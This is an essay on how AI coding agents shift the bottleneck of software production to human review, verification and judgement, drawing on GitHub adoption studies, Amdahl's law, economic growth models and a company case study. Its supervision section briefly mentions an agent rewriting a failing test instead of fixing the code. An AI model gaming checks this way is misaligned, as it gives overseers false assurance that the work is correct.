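# Review, verification and judgement as bottlenecks when AI agents do production work

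## What changes when AI agents do the drafting

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a search engine, without a person directing each step. Programmers adopted agents early, and people now also use them to draft mathematical proofs, data analyses, legal documents and business reports. Agents produce this work faster than people can read it. Somebody still has to decide what to make, check the drafts, choose among them and take responsibility for the final version. If drafting comes to take little time and effort but these steps still take a lot, they may become the bottleneck, the part of the process that limits how much the whole can deliver.

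This is easiest to see in software, partly because AI tools have advanced furthest there and partly because code-sharing systems record nearly every step of the work. Other fields may turn out differently.

### One change, from complaint to release

Suppose the button that exports a report from a web application has stopped working. A user complains, and someone on the team writes the fault up as an issue, an entry in a shared list of work. After some discussion, the team adds a specification to the issue, which states what the fix must do, precisely enough to check the fix against. It might require the exported file to contain every row, even for the largest accounts. A developer takes the issue and opens a branch, a separate line of the code where the work won't disturb anyone else's. The developer edits a few files and records the related changes together, with a short description, as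 a commit.

When the fix seems finished, the developer submits a pull request, a proposed change to the program, for others to review. Review means reading finished work to decide whether to accept, change or reject it. If a colleague accepts the fix, someone merges it into the main version of the program. Users still have the broken button until the next release, a numbered, packaged version of the program with a list of changes.

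Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, sort AI coding tools by where they enter this sequence. Autocomplete came first. The code-hosting platform GitHub launched Copilot in June 2022, and early versions did little more than suggest the next few lines as the developer typed. The developer accepted or ignored each suggestion and did everything else by hand.

From early 2025 developers could describe the fault to an agent. The agent searches the code, edits several files, runs the tests and tries again when they fail. The developer watches, approves the edits and stays responsible for putting them into the program. In May 2025 GitHub introduced an agent that works alone. The developer assigns it the issue, as they would to a colleague. The agent starts a machine in the cloud, finds the relevant code, changes it, tests it and returns a draft pull request, which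 may be the first the developer sees of the work. Some products, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, run either way, so the two ways of working differ in the size of the task and how closely someone watches.

| Step | No AI | Autocomplete | Agent the developer watches | Agent working alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| Code | Person | Person, with suggestions | Agent; person approves edits | Agent |
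| Commit | Person | Person | Person, with the agent's help | Agent |
| Pull request | Person | Person | Person, with the agent's help | Agent |
| Review | Person | Person | Person, with the agent's help | Person |
| Merge | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| Release | Person | Person | Person | Person |

When an agent works alone, the person writes the specification, then has nothing to do until the pull request arrives. The review row is already out of date in places. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, an automated reviewer (an AI system that reads proposed work and reports faults or approves it) now checks each change before it can merge, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*.

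Demirer and colleagues model this chain on the strong assumption that an agent's draft adds nothing to output until a person has reviewed it. How much the agent helps then depends on how much review each draft needs. They also allow for a limiting case in which drafts need no review, which they call full automation. Much of the disagreement is about how close real work can get to that limit.

### Verification, judgement and supervision

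Human oversight involves at least three jobs, though people often speak of it as one. A firm can lack capacity for one of them while having plenty for the others.

Verification means establishing that a piece of work is correct, by reading, testing, measuring or proof. For the export button, that means running the export on a very large account and counting the rows, or reading the new code to make sure it doesn't show one customer's data to another. For a legal brief, it means opening every cited case to confirm that it exists and that the court held what the brief says it held. Verification grows with the amount of drafting, unless somebody finds a way to check that takes less work.

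Judgement is deciding what is worth doing, what counts as good, and which result to use or trust. For example, a team might decide to drop the button for exporting reports because hardly anyone uses it any more. A legal brief can cite every case accurately and still lose because it leads with its weakest argument, and checking the citations won't reveal that. Verification and judgement often happen together, as when a code reviewer asks whether a change works and whether the program should have it.

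Supervision means directing and watching agents while they work, and stepping in when needed. A developer might notice that an agent has started rewriting a failing test instead of repairing the code. A scientist might see that an agent analysing a clinical trial has begun to exclude every patient with an incomplete record, and stop it before later steps build on that choice. Supervision requires attention at particular moments, so it gets harder as one person runs more agents at once, even if each agent produces very little.

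The three also trade off against each other. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025, and more than half said they could "fully delegate" only 0–20% of their work to Claude. Respondents handed over work they could check easily, "where validation effort isn't large in comparison to creation effort" as one put it, and mostly kept design decisions and matters of "taste". Their answers concern models that are now several generations old, and even then engineers said the boundary kept shifting. Anthropic's later analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, which ran to April 2026, points to a similar split, with people making most of the decisions about what to do and Claude making most of those about how to do it.

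In an April 2026 experiment, Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed all the experiments, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric. Once the rubric existed, nobody had to read each experiment to know whether it had worked, so judgement at the start replaced much of the verification at the end. Some verification was still needed, because the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-scale production models, and the score could not have revealed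 this.

### How much more code

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26 ahead of selling shares to the public and amended a week later, reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September. From July to September, the average daily volume of code per engineer was more than 45 times the 2024 average. Both figures are from the amended version, as quoted in Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026).

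A few months earlier, the multiple was only eight. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Going from 8 to 45 in one quarter would be extraordinary, and some of the jump may come from comparing different statistics. The smaller figure describes a typical engineer, while the larger is an average, which a few people running many agents could pull up.

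The 90% figure also depends on which code is counted. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in 2025 that AI was writing 90% of the company's code, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* put the share of merged lines nearer 50%, and higher if throwaway scripts were included. By Anthropic's count, the share of merged lines had passed 80% by May 2026, up from the low single digits before Claude Code appeared in February 2025, so the choice of definition now matters less.

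In January 2026, Boris Cherny, who heads Claude Code, told followers he had shipped 22 pull requests one day and 27 the day before, all written by Claude (Fortune, 2026). Twenty-seven in an eight-hour day leaves under 18 minutes for each, including reading it and deciding what it should do. Across GitHub, developers and their agents made roughly a billion commits in all of 2025, and by mid-2026 they were making 275 million a week.

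Lines of code overstate the value of AI drafting because they measure quantity, and a long fix may be no better than a short one. Anthropic concedes that its eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. When it polled 130 research staff in March 2026, the median answer was that AI let them produce about four times as much, and the company thought even that somewhat high. Some of the extra code also goes into jobs that may well be useful but that nobody would have thought worth the effort before. In the 2025 survey, staff put such jobs at 27% of their Claude-assisted work.

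The gap shows up outside Anthropic as well. Demirer and colleagues followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. With all three kinds of tool in use, lines of code rose to 17.3 times the earlier level, pull requests to 2.5 times and releases to 1.3 times. Slow reviewers can't explain the whole drop from 17.3 to 1.3, because most of it comes before the pull request, when no colleague has yet been asked to read the code. Part of the explanation is probably that agents write a lot of lines per change. The drop from 2.5 to 1.3 is more likely to reflect a bottleneck in review and release, although each release may also contain more changes than it used to.

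The closest thing to a measure of Anthropic's final output is how fast it improves its AI systems. AP (2026) reported in November that an independent monitoring group estimated this pace at about twice that of a year before. That estimate uses a baseline of one year ago, while the figure of 45 uses the 2024 average, so dividing 45 by 2 would not give a valid ratio. Still, the gap is large enough that the different baselines seem unlikely to explain all of it.

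### The claim and its rival

That contrast may arise because automating production moves the limit on output to review and judgement, which is the claim under test here. *Anthropic Technical Expert* (Richmond, 2026) quotes Fiona Fung, who manages the Claude Code team, as saying, "Coding is no longer the bottleneck." Anthropic has said that human code review became a new bottleneck as more code moved around the company. Similarly, it says staff working with Claude now come up with far more projects than the company can pursue. In computer security, Claude Mythos Preview, a model from spring 2026, found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities within weeks, and defenders now struggle to patch vulnerabilities as fast as AI finds them.

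The idea is much older than these systems. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl argued that the part of a program that has to run in sequence limits the gain from adding processors. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating an industrial plant leaves its operators with the hardest work, watching for rare failures and taking over when they happen.

The main rival claim is that machines will also take over review and judgement, making any human bottleneck temporary. Some evidence already supports this. Anthropic ran its automated reviewer over past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, all of which the people involved had missed. *Claude.ai is about 3x faster after 3,000+ changes* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a two-week sprint in which Claude wrote the fixes across more than 3,000 changes, over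 200 a day, with no reported rollbacks (reversals of changes that went wrong). The lack of rollbacks is modest evidence, since teams roll back only for serious faults that somebody notices. *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (Reuters, 2026) reports that, by the company's own measure, Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work.

Judgement is harder to test. Anthropic took 129 moments at which its researchers had gone off on an unhelpful detour, showed Claude models only the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than the researcher's actual next step. The best model of November 2025 beat the human choice 51% of the time, and the best of April 2026 beat it 64% of the time. Because the researchers had chosen badly at these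 moments, a score above half doesn't mean the model has better judgement than they do. On 127 other moments, where the person's next move was strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. The rise over five months is more informative. Anthropic suggests that research taste "might be just another AI capability", one that models fail at for a while and then get good at.

If human review remains the bottleneck, adding agents should mostly lengthen the queue of unread work, and another good reviewer should help more than a thousand more drafts. If the rival claim is right, the share of work that no person reads should rise without a matching rise in escaped defects, the errors that reach the user because checking missed them.

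A firm might also choose to keep human review. In the filing that Europa Press quotes, Anthropic says it does not expect to be able to use Claude safely to design and build successor models without meaningful human supervision or understanding, even if that becomes technically possible. Human review would then set the pace because the company had chosen to require it, however good the automated reviewers had become.

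## How a slow human step limits the gain from automation

Suppose a change to a program takes ten hours of work from request to release, with three hours spent drafting the code and seven spent specifying, reviewing and releasing it. An agent that drafts ten times as fast cuts the three hours to 18 minutes, so the change takes 7.3 hours and the team works 1.37 times as fast as before. Even if the agent drafted instantly, the other seven hours would remain, so faster drafting alone can't make the team more than 1.43 times as fast.

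Amdahl's law, which grew out of Gene Amdahl's 1967 argument about computer processors, puts this in a formula:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on the step that gets faster, and k is how many times faster it gets. As k grows, p/k shrinks towards zero and the speedup approaches 1/(1 − p). That limit is 1.43 when drafting takes 30% of the time and 10 when it takes 90%, so the possible gain is small mainly where drafting was a modest part of the job. Once drafting is instant, further gains have to come from the other steps. In a ten-hour job where drafting took three hours and review takes four, halving the review time raises the speedup from 1.43 to 2.

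*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the law to AI agents, treating the agents as the processors and the parts of a task that are new enough to need a person's thinking as the work that must run in sequence. Adding agents does not shorten those parts.

Amdahl's law assumes that the job stays the same size, but in 1988 the computer scientist John Gustafson pointed out that people with faster machines often take on bigger jobs. Someone with a hundred agents might run a hundred versions of a simulation in the time that one used to take. *The Novelty Bottleneck* accepts that agents can add value this way, at least for routine work. Taking on more work helps much less if the extra work needs extra review. A hundred simulations may take little more reading than one if their results feed a single chart, but with pull requests, each one needs its own review.

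### A model that allows some substitution

More drafting can sometimes make up for missing review, which Amdahl's law assumes is impossible. For example, a developer might ask an agent for three versions of a fix, keep the one that passes the most tests, and read it less closely than they would a single version. The model in Demirer and colleagues' study of GitHub developers allows for this substitution and treats its extent as something to estimate.

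The model divides software production into six layers, which are lines of code, files, commits, pull requests, projects and releases. Above the first layer, each one combines the output of the layer below with effort at that layer, such as review, coordination and design decisions. AI can help in two ways. It can make a person's own effort go further, as autocomplete does for typing code. It can also produce the work itself, and then the amount that counts is

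min(a, φh)

where a is the amount the AI produces, h is the hours people spend reviewing it, and φ (phi) is how much work they can review in an hour. Say agents open 400 pull requests a week, and a team has 20 hours for review and gets through two an hour. Only 40 pull requests count. If the agents open 4,000, still only 40 count. If they write pull requests that are easier to check, so that the team gets through four an hour, 80 count, which is the same gain as doubling the hours of review.

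How far a gain at one layer reaches the next depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), a number for how easily one input can replace another. Above 1, plentiful code can largely make up for scarce review. Below 1, the two are complements and the scarcer one limits output. If output at one layer rises by a factor of A, and human effort at the next layer stays the same, output at the next layer rises by a factor of

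[θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The remaining term, θ (theta), measures how heavily the next layer depends on the one below. If θ is 0.5, a 1% rise in the lower layer raises the next layer by about 0.5%.

If θ = 0.5 and σ = 0.25, code and review are strong complements and ρ is −3. For a tenfold gain, A^ρ is 10^−3, or 0.001, so the bracket comes to 0.5005. Raising that to the power −1/3 gives 1.26, a rise of 26%. For an infinite gain, the bracket is exactly 0.5 and the result is still 1.26 to two decimal places. Doubling the output of the step below already gives a rise of 21%, so the pass-through, the share of a gain at one step that reaches the next, falls from 21% for a doubling to about 3% for a tenfold gain.

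The ceiling depends heavily on σ. With θ still at 0.5, an infinite gain in one layer multiplies the next layer by at most two when σ is 0.5 and by at most eight when σ is 0.75. There is no ceiling when σ is 1 or above.

A gain in lines of code passes through five more layers before release and shrinks at each one, while a gain in pull requests passes through only two. A tool that enters closer to release therefore increases releases more. With θ at 0.75 and σ at 0.25, the values Demirer and colleagues arrive at, ten times as many lines of code would increase releases by about 9%, and ten times as many pull requests would increase them by about 32%. By the same formula, a 20% rise in pull requests would increase releases as much as an unlimited supply of code.

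### From lines of code to releases

To test whether gains shrink this way, Demirer and colleagues combined public GitHub activity with Microsoft's records of who used GitHub Copilot. They dated each developer's adoption of a tool from evidence such as the start of a subscription, a configuration file that Claude Code reads, or the first pull request from an agent. They compared adopters with matched developers from a year earlier, because many people who appeared not to use AI in the same year may have been using it privately.

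Developers often pick up a new tool just as they start a burst of work, so activity might have risen without it. The researchers tested for this with two products that involve no AI, GitHub Pro (a paid subscription) and Docker (which packages software so that it runs the same way on any machine). Commits jumped after people adopted either one, but the increase faded almost entirely for GitHub Pro and settled at 23% for Docker, compared with 109% for agents that the developer watches. A burst of work could explain some of the measured gain from agents, but probably not most of it.

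The table gives the effects 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, when the early rush of experimenting had passed.

| Weekly output | Autocomplete | Agent the developer watches | Agent working alone | All three, as a multiple of the earlier level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3 |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | 3.9 |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | 2.5 |
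| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5 |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | No estimate | 1.3 |

The last column adds the three effects. The autocomplete figures come from people who adopted it in 2022 and the agent figures from people who adopted agents in 2025, so the 17.3 doesn't describe any one group of developers. The figure for releases also leaves out any separate contribution from agents working alone, which the researchers couldn't isolate.

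Most of the pattern fits the model. Gains shrink as work moves toward release, and agents that work alone, which open pull requests themselves, raise pull requests by more than they raise commits. The average increase in releases combines very different results, though. Releases rose by 29% among Claude Code users, but by about 1% among users of GitHub's own agent and even less among users of OpenAI's Codex. The last two figures are not distinguishable from zero. Claude Code may be the better tool, or it may have attracted more skilled developers.

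The researchers then looked at whether people used the extra software. On Apple's App Store, new apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. New Chrome extensions rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 by mid-2026. On Google Play, a long decline in new apps stopped and partly reversed. Total use of new apps and extensions in their first three months, which the researchers measured by ratings on Apple's store and downloads on the other two, did not rise on any of the three. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%.

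### Where the estimate of 0.25 comes from

Demirer and colleagues estimated σ from the autocomplete figures alone. Autocomplete helps only with writing lines, so any gain in files, commits or releases must have passed up through the layers. They started with the 228% rise in lines, applied the pass-through formula five times, and looked for the θ and σ that best matched the five gains they had measured at the higher layers. For simplicity, they assumed that both values were the same at every layer. The best fit was a θ of about 0.75 and a σ of about 0.25. These values give rises of 54% in files, 30% in commits, 19% in pull requests, 13% in projects and 9% in releases, which are fairly close to the measured figures except for pull requests.

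The low estimate of σ is weaker evidence than its good fit suggests. A low σ implies that most of a gain disappears at the first layer it meets, and in the data a 228% rise in lines becomes a 51% rise in files. But the estimate depends mostly on that one drop, which happens before anyone reviews a pull request. If the calculation starts from files, a σ of 1 with a θ of 0.65 fits the four later gains about as well as a σ of 0.25 does, and a σ of 1 implies no ceiling. The rise in lines may also overstate the gain, if developers accept longer suggestions than they would have typed. Demirer and colleagues think wordy code is not a problem for autocomplete, because the developer accepts or rejects each suggestion. They also call their production function "highly stylized" and don't claim to have identified the true one.

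Commits and pull requests rose more than these values predict. From the rise in lines alone, the formula predicts about 32% more commits and 20% more pull requests for agents that the developer watches, but the measured rises were 109% and 65%. The researchers conclude that agents also help directly with the later layers, for example by summarising changes. That is plausible, but a higher σ would produce a similar excess.

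Research outside software also supports a low elasticity. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, use an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3 for the whole economy. They rely partly on earlier estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour, which mostly fall between 0.3 and 0.7. They argue that the elasticity between tasks must be lower than the one between capital and labour, because firms can also replace labour with capital by handing whole tasks to machines.

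Their other evidence is the share of business income that goes to computers. A chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share fell from around 4.3% at the end of the 1990s to 3.0% recently. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms would have bought so much of it that its share rose. The falling share suggests that other things firms need soon limit the gain from computing. They may limit the gain from AI drafts too, but this evidence doesn't show that review in particular will be the limit.

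### Weak links and O-rings

Economists studied this problem long before AI agents existed. *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) models products that a single mistake can ruin. It is named after the rubber seals that failed in the cold in 1986, causing the space shuttle Challenger to break apart. In the theory, each worker's quality is the share of the product's value that survives that worker's task, and the qualities multiply. If ten tasks each preserve 99% of the value, the product keeps about 90%. If one of the ten preserves only 50%, the product keeps less than half, however well people do the other nine.

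Kremer assumes that quantity can't replace quality, so two mediocre chefs are no substitute for a good one. Similarly, a team might have enough time to review every draft and still release poor software because its reviewers miss too much. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, applies the same reasoning to the tasks within one job, where a programmer whose code only partly works hasn't really done the job.

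The idea of weak links extends this to whole economies. Jones (2011), in *Intermediate Goods and Weak Links in the Theory of Economic Development*, argued that a problem at one point in a production chain can sharply reduce final output, and that this helps explain why some countries are so much poorer than others. In the later model by Jones and Tonetti, total output stays finite even when the output of some tasks is infinite. If the output of every task but one were infinite, total output would equal the output of the remaining task.

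Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that computers can invert a matrix, a table of numbers, very quickly, but people "must still decide what matrix to invert". In Jones's model, fully automating tasks that make up a share s of spending multiplies output by at most 1/(1 − s). This is Amdahl's limit with shares of spending in place of shares of time. Demirer and colleagues show that their ceiling reduces to the same expression when σ is 0.5.

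### Moving people to the slow step

The pass-through formula holds human effort fixed, but people who no longer have to draft can do something else. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge this, but keep effort fixed because they can't solve the full problem neatly. This assumption makes a big difference to the result. If a developer splits the day evenly between writing and reviewing, with θ at 0.5 and σ at 0.25 as before, unlimited code raises output by 26% when review hours stay the same. If the developer spends the writing time on review too, review hours double and output rises to about 2.5 times its old level. Amdahl's law already assumes a shift like this, since a team gets 1.43 times as much done only if it spends the three saved hours on the next change.

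So moving people raises the limit a good deal but doesn't remove it. Gans and Goldfarb (2026) show in *O-Ring Automation* how the same shift can improve quality. In their model, a worker has a fixed amount of time and spends more of it on each remaining task when machines take over the others. If someone divides eight hours evenly among four tasks, and a machine takes over two and does them equally well, the other two now get four hours each. If the extra time makes each of them 20% better, the product is 44% better, because the qualities of the tasks multiply. Automating one task therefore changes how much a firm gains from automating the next, so adding up the gains task by task gives the wrong total.

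Kremer's theory also implies that when tasks follow one another, the most skilled workers belong at the later stages, because a late mistake wastes all the earlier work. In his example, one assistant in Rembrandt's studio prepared the canvas, another painted most of the figure, and Rembrandt added the face and hands if the work so far was good enough. A software firm that applied this theory would move its best engineers from writing code to reviewing and releasing it. In an interview with Eastwood in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Demirer similarly suggests smaller teams and more resources for merging, releasing and maintaining software.

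Moving programmers from writing code to reviewing it may help less than the arithmetic implies. Not every good programmer is a good reviewer, and reviewing may depend on skills that people keep up by writing code. *Workflows and Automation* models how doing one task makes a worker better at related ones. In its model, automating the first few tasks in a related group adds little or nothing, because workers still do them by hand to stay good at the others. The gain is larger once machines can do the rest of the group too.

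This objection applies less to the measured results than to the formula. Nobody fixed how the developers divided their time, so the 20% rise in releases already includes any shifts they made on their own within 30 weeks. It wouldn't include slower changes, such as a firm retraining its programmers or hiring more reviewers.

### What the release figures miss

Code takes time to reach users, but this delay seems unlikely to explain most of the gap between the effects on lines of code and on releases after 21 to 30 weeks. The typical Claude Code user in the release figures was already seeing a release about every other week before adopting the tool. There is some sign of a delay in the data, since the effect on releases builds gradually while the effect on lines of code is steady from about the fifth week.

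The way the study counts releases is probably a bigger problem. For each developer, it counts how many recent projects had at least one release in a given week. A project that goes from one release a week to five counts the same as before, and so does one whose releases become five times as large. The study also measures growth against each developer's own earlier average, so it leaves out anyone who had no releases in the weeks before adoption. That left only 2,800 of about 17,300 Claude Code users, and excluded anyone who made their first release with an agent's help. Both choices probably make the gain look smaller than it was.

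The data also come only from public projects, and most commercial software is private. Using GitHub's internal records for November 2025, Demirer and colleagues found that their public measure captured 24% of the people who used agents that work alone, and 73% of the use by those it captured. The second figure is reassuring about the developers in the sample, but the other three-quarters of users left no public trace and may well work differently.

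Public projects include many hobbyists, and the results give each developer's percentage change equal weight. Going from one commit a week to two counts as a 100% gain, the same as going from 50 to 100. With agents that the developer watches, commits rose by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active. Full-time professionals are likely to be closer to the second figure, so firms' gains in code will probably be smaller than the averages.

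It is harder to say whether less of the gain would then be lost before release. Many public projects have a single author who merges their own work, so a shortage of reviewers can't be what slows them. Firms often require a colleague's approval, so evidence from inside firms bears more directly on review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), for example, follows a company that ordered its developers to double their output.

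### Too few reviewers or too few users

The app-store figures seem to extend the pattern from releases to use, but people have limited time to spend on their phones and find most apps through search rankings and recommendations that can feature only a few at a time. If the number of new apps doubles while attention stays the same, the average new app gets half as many users even if it is just as good as before, and adding reviewers wouldn't change that.

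Demirer and colleagues say they can't separate this explanation from another, that the new apps are worse because developers can now produce an app quickly but still need just as long to test and improve it. Both probably contribute. Quick drafting also makes it worthwhile to publish apps that were never going to have many users, such as one that tracks a local football team's fixtures.

The stores show that a large increase in software can produce little or no increase in use, but they are poor evidence that review is the reason. Software that a firm builds for its own staff would be a better test because it already has users, but the study doesn't cover it.

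### If machines review too

The model has a ceiling only because people still do some of the work at the later layers. Fully automating a layer corresponds to an infinite φ, which removes the limit at that layer. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that coding agents can already serve every purpose of code review more cheaply than people can, which would make φ close to infinite for code.

In the ten-hour example, drafting took three hours and review took four. If both become instant, the three hours of specifying and releasing remain, which limits the speedup to 3.3, compared with 1.43 when only drafting is instant. The bottleneck is then deciding what to build and releasing it. To remove that limit, machines would have to take over those steps too, or people would have to do them for many changes at once. For example, if one decision leads to a thousand useful changes, each change takes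 very little human time.

Agents already do some of the work on commits and pull requests. Demirer and colleagues expect the gap between code and releases to narrow if AI takes over more of the later stages. Their estimates mostly describe tools from 2025, so the gap may already be smaller.

A wider argument about economic growth also centres on how quickly the last human steps will disappear. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes much of the difference between economists' cautious forecasts and AI researchers' bold ones to how seriously each group takes weak links. Jones and Tonetti find that growth explodes only once the last weak links are gone. They project that growth will reach just 2.5% a year by 2075 if automation continues at its historical pace, but will explode around 2060 if the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has.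 Their data for the first pace end in 2023 and for the second in 2017, before agents were doing much work, so both dates could easily be too late.

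## What happened to code review when output grew

A reviewer who can get through ten pull requests a day may seem to have time to spare when only eight or nine arrive. But changes come in bursts, and some take much longer to read than others, so a queue forms well before the reviewer runs out of hours. In the simplest model, where both the arrivals and the reviewing times vary at random, the average time from submission to decision is

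1 / (μ − λ)

where μ (mu) is the number of changes the reviewer can handle in a day and λ (lambda) is the number that arrive. With a capacity of ten and eight arrivals, the average change takes half a day. If arrivals rise to 9.5, it takes two days, and at 9.9 it takes ten. Reading the change accounts for only a tenth of a day in each case, and waiting accounts for the rest.

If reviewers can finish ten changes a day and more than ten arrive each day, the backlog grows without limit. With 12 arriving every day, it grows by two a day and reaches 100 after ten working weeks.

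Real teams cope somewhat better than this. Several reviewers sharing one queue can absorb a burst that would overwhelm one person. The queue's growth also used to be limited because the same people wrote and reviewed the code, and developers weren't adding to the queue while they reviewed. Agents weaken that limit because they can open more pull requests while earlier ones are still waiting.

A team that gets more changes than it can review could ask its agents for less work, but it would give up some of the output it adopted them for. Otherwise it has to add reviewers, read each change less closely, accept some changes without a human reading them, or use an automated reviewer.

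A large firm can handle much of the extra code review by adding reviewers. According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-written software, the payments company Stripe merges over 1,300 pull requests a week in which agents wrote all the code. If each took 20 minutes to read, the work would occupy about 11 full-time reviewers. A company with thousands of engineers can afford that, but a small one whose agents produce as much code can't.

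### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* follows a mid-sized company that sells software to other businesses. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told several hundred engineers to double their output within twelve months by using AI, and chose merged pull requests per engineer per month as the measure. The company paid for AI coding tools without capping their use. The researchers obtained records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, as well as logs of when each developer used the coding tools Cursor and Claude Code.

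To estimate the effect of AI, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after that person started using it, then subtracted the change in output over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had not changed. Because everyone faced the same target, this removes most of the effect of pressure from management. It can't rule out that some developers started using AI in the same month they decided to work harder.

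In early 2025 the average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month. By April 2026 the figure was 44.3, and the company had reached its target two months early. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and continued to grow with use, reaching about 1.5 times its earlier level. The rest of the doubling came in early 2026, when output rose among both users and non-users, and the researchers can't say how much of that rise was due to AI.

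The extra pull requests seem to have been real work. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, whereas it would have shrunk if developers had met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. By then, spending on Claude Code had reached $856 per developer per month, or about $19 per pull request. An American engineer might earn that in 20 minutes, so a careful review could easily cost more than the draft.

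The company also had more active developers, so total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level. The number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to review, and these were typically longer.

The share of pull requests that got any human review fell from 89% to 68%. The share on which a reviewer wrote at least one comment fell from 39% to 21%, while the share approved by a person without comment stayed at about half. Automated review coverage rose from about 19% of pull requests to about 84%.

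The percentages alone don't show how much reviewing people still did, because the total number of pull requests was growing so fast. The table converts the percentages to approximate counts for every 100 pull requests the company handled in early 2025.

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Substantive human review | 39 | 65 |
| Silent approval | 50 | 146 |
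| No human review | 11 | 99 |

People commented on about two-thirds more pull requests than before, but there were 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the average per reviewer rose only slightly. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. Each reviewer's capacity for commenting seems to have been nearly fixed, so the company got more substantive reviews mainly by having more reviewers. Most of the additional pull requests were either approved without comment or not reviewed by any person.

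Reviewers may approve a change without comment because it is short and plainly correct, or because an automated reviewer has already pointed out the small faults that a person would once have mentioned. The fall in substantive reviews therefore probably overstates the loss of scrutiny. But requiring a person to approve every change does little to guarantee that anyone reads it closely. *Vibe Coding* reports that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, put the share of the company's new code that AI generates and engineers approve at 75% in 2026. That figure doesn't show how closely the engineers read the code.

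### How the queue seemed to recover

The company's delays followed the queueing model for a while. During 2025, as volume outgrew reviewers' capacity, the time from first commit to merge rose until one in ten merged pull requests took more than about 66 hours. Then the figure fell, which could be mistaken for a sign that review had caught up.

Review mostly did not get faster for pull requests that received a substantive review. Before output surged, the slowest tenth of these took more than about 63 hours. That threshold rose to about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. The figure for all pull requests improved because the share of merged pull requests with a substantive review fell from a peak of about 48% to 21%. Late in the period, the company also began approving some changes automatically.

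AI-written changes took longer to review even when the researchers compared pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month. After the target was set, AI-written changes took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to a merge and drew about 9% more human comments, but went through no more rounds of revision. Reviewers may have needed more explanation of code that its nominal author hadn't written. Developers may also have given agents the more complicated changes, which would have been slow to review anyway.

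### What a steady revert rate leaves out

The share of the company's pull requests that were reverts, which undo a change after it has merged, fell slightly even though fewer people were reading the code. Reverts per developer rose to 1.4 times the earlier level, while pull requests per developer rose to 1.8 times.

The researchers also checked whether authors soon had to repair their AI-written code. Within a week of merging an AI-written change, authors were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after merging other changes, but they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature there. They seem to have been busier in general, rather than especially busy with repairs.

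These results make a sudden collapse in quality unlikely, but they are weak evidence that quality held up. A revert happens only if somebody notices a fault, traces it to a particular change and decides that undoing the change is better than repairing it. Developers who can get a repair from an agent in minutes probably have less reason to revert. Bug fixes per developer grew to 2.6 times their earlier level, faster than any other type of pull request. The researchers couldn't tell whether these fixed faults in new code or old faults that nobody had had time for.

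The revert rate also leaves out faults that take a long time to cause trouble. Suppose one change in 100 breaks the program at once and is reverted, and two more contain slower faults, such as a security hole or logic that nobody will understand next year. If weaker review raised the number of slower faults from two to four, the revert rate would still be 1%. Safe changes may also have been more likely to carry the company's label for AI-written code, which would make AI look better than it was.

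Research on faults that take longer to appear is mixed. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* cites an earlier study by some of the same researchers, which found that Cursor made open-source code more complex over the long term. It also cites a study by Popescu and colleagues in which developers rewrote agents' code more often than other code. But in a controlled experiment by Borg and colleagues, which the paper also cites, developers who took over code written with AI help had no more difficulty maintaining it. Settling the question for this company would have required records of incidents and escaped defects over a longer period.

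### Hundreds of firms with a smaller surge

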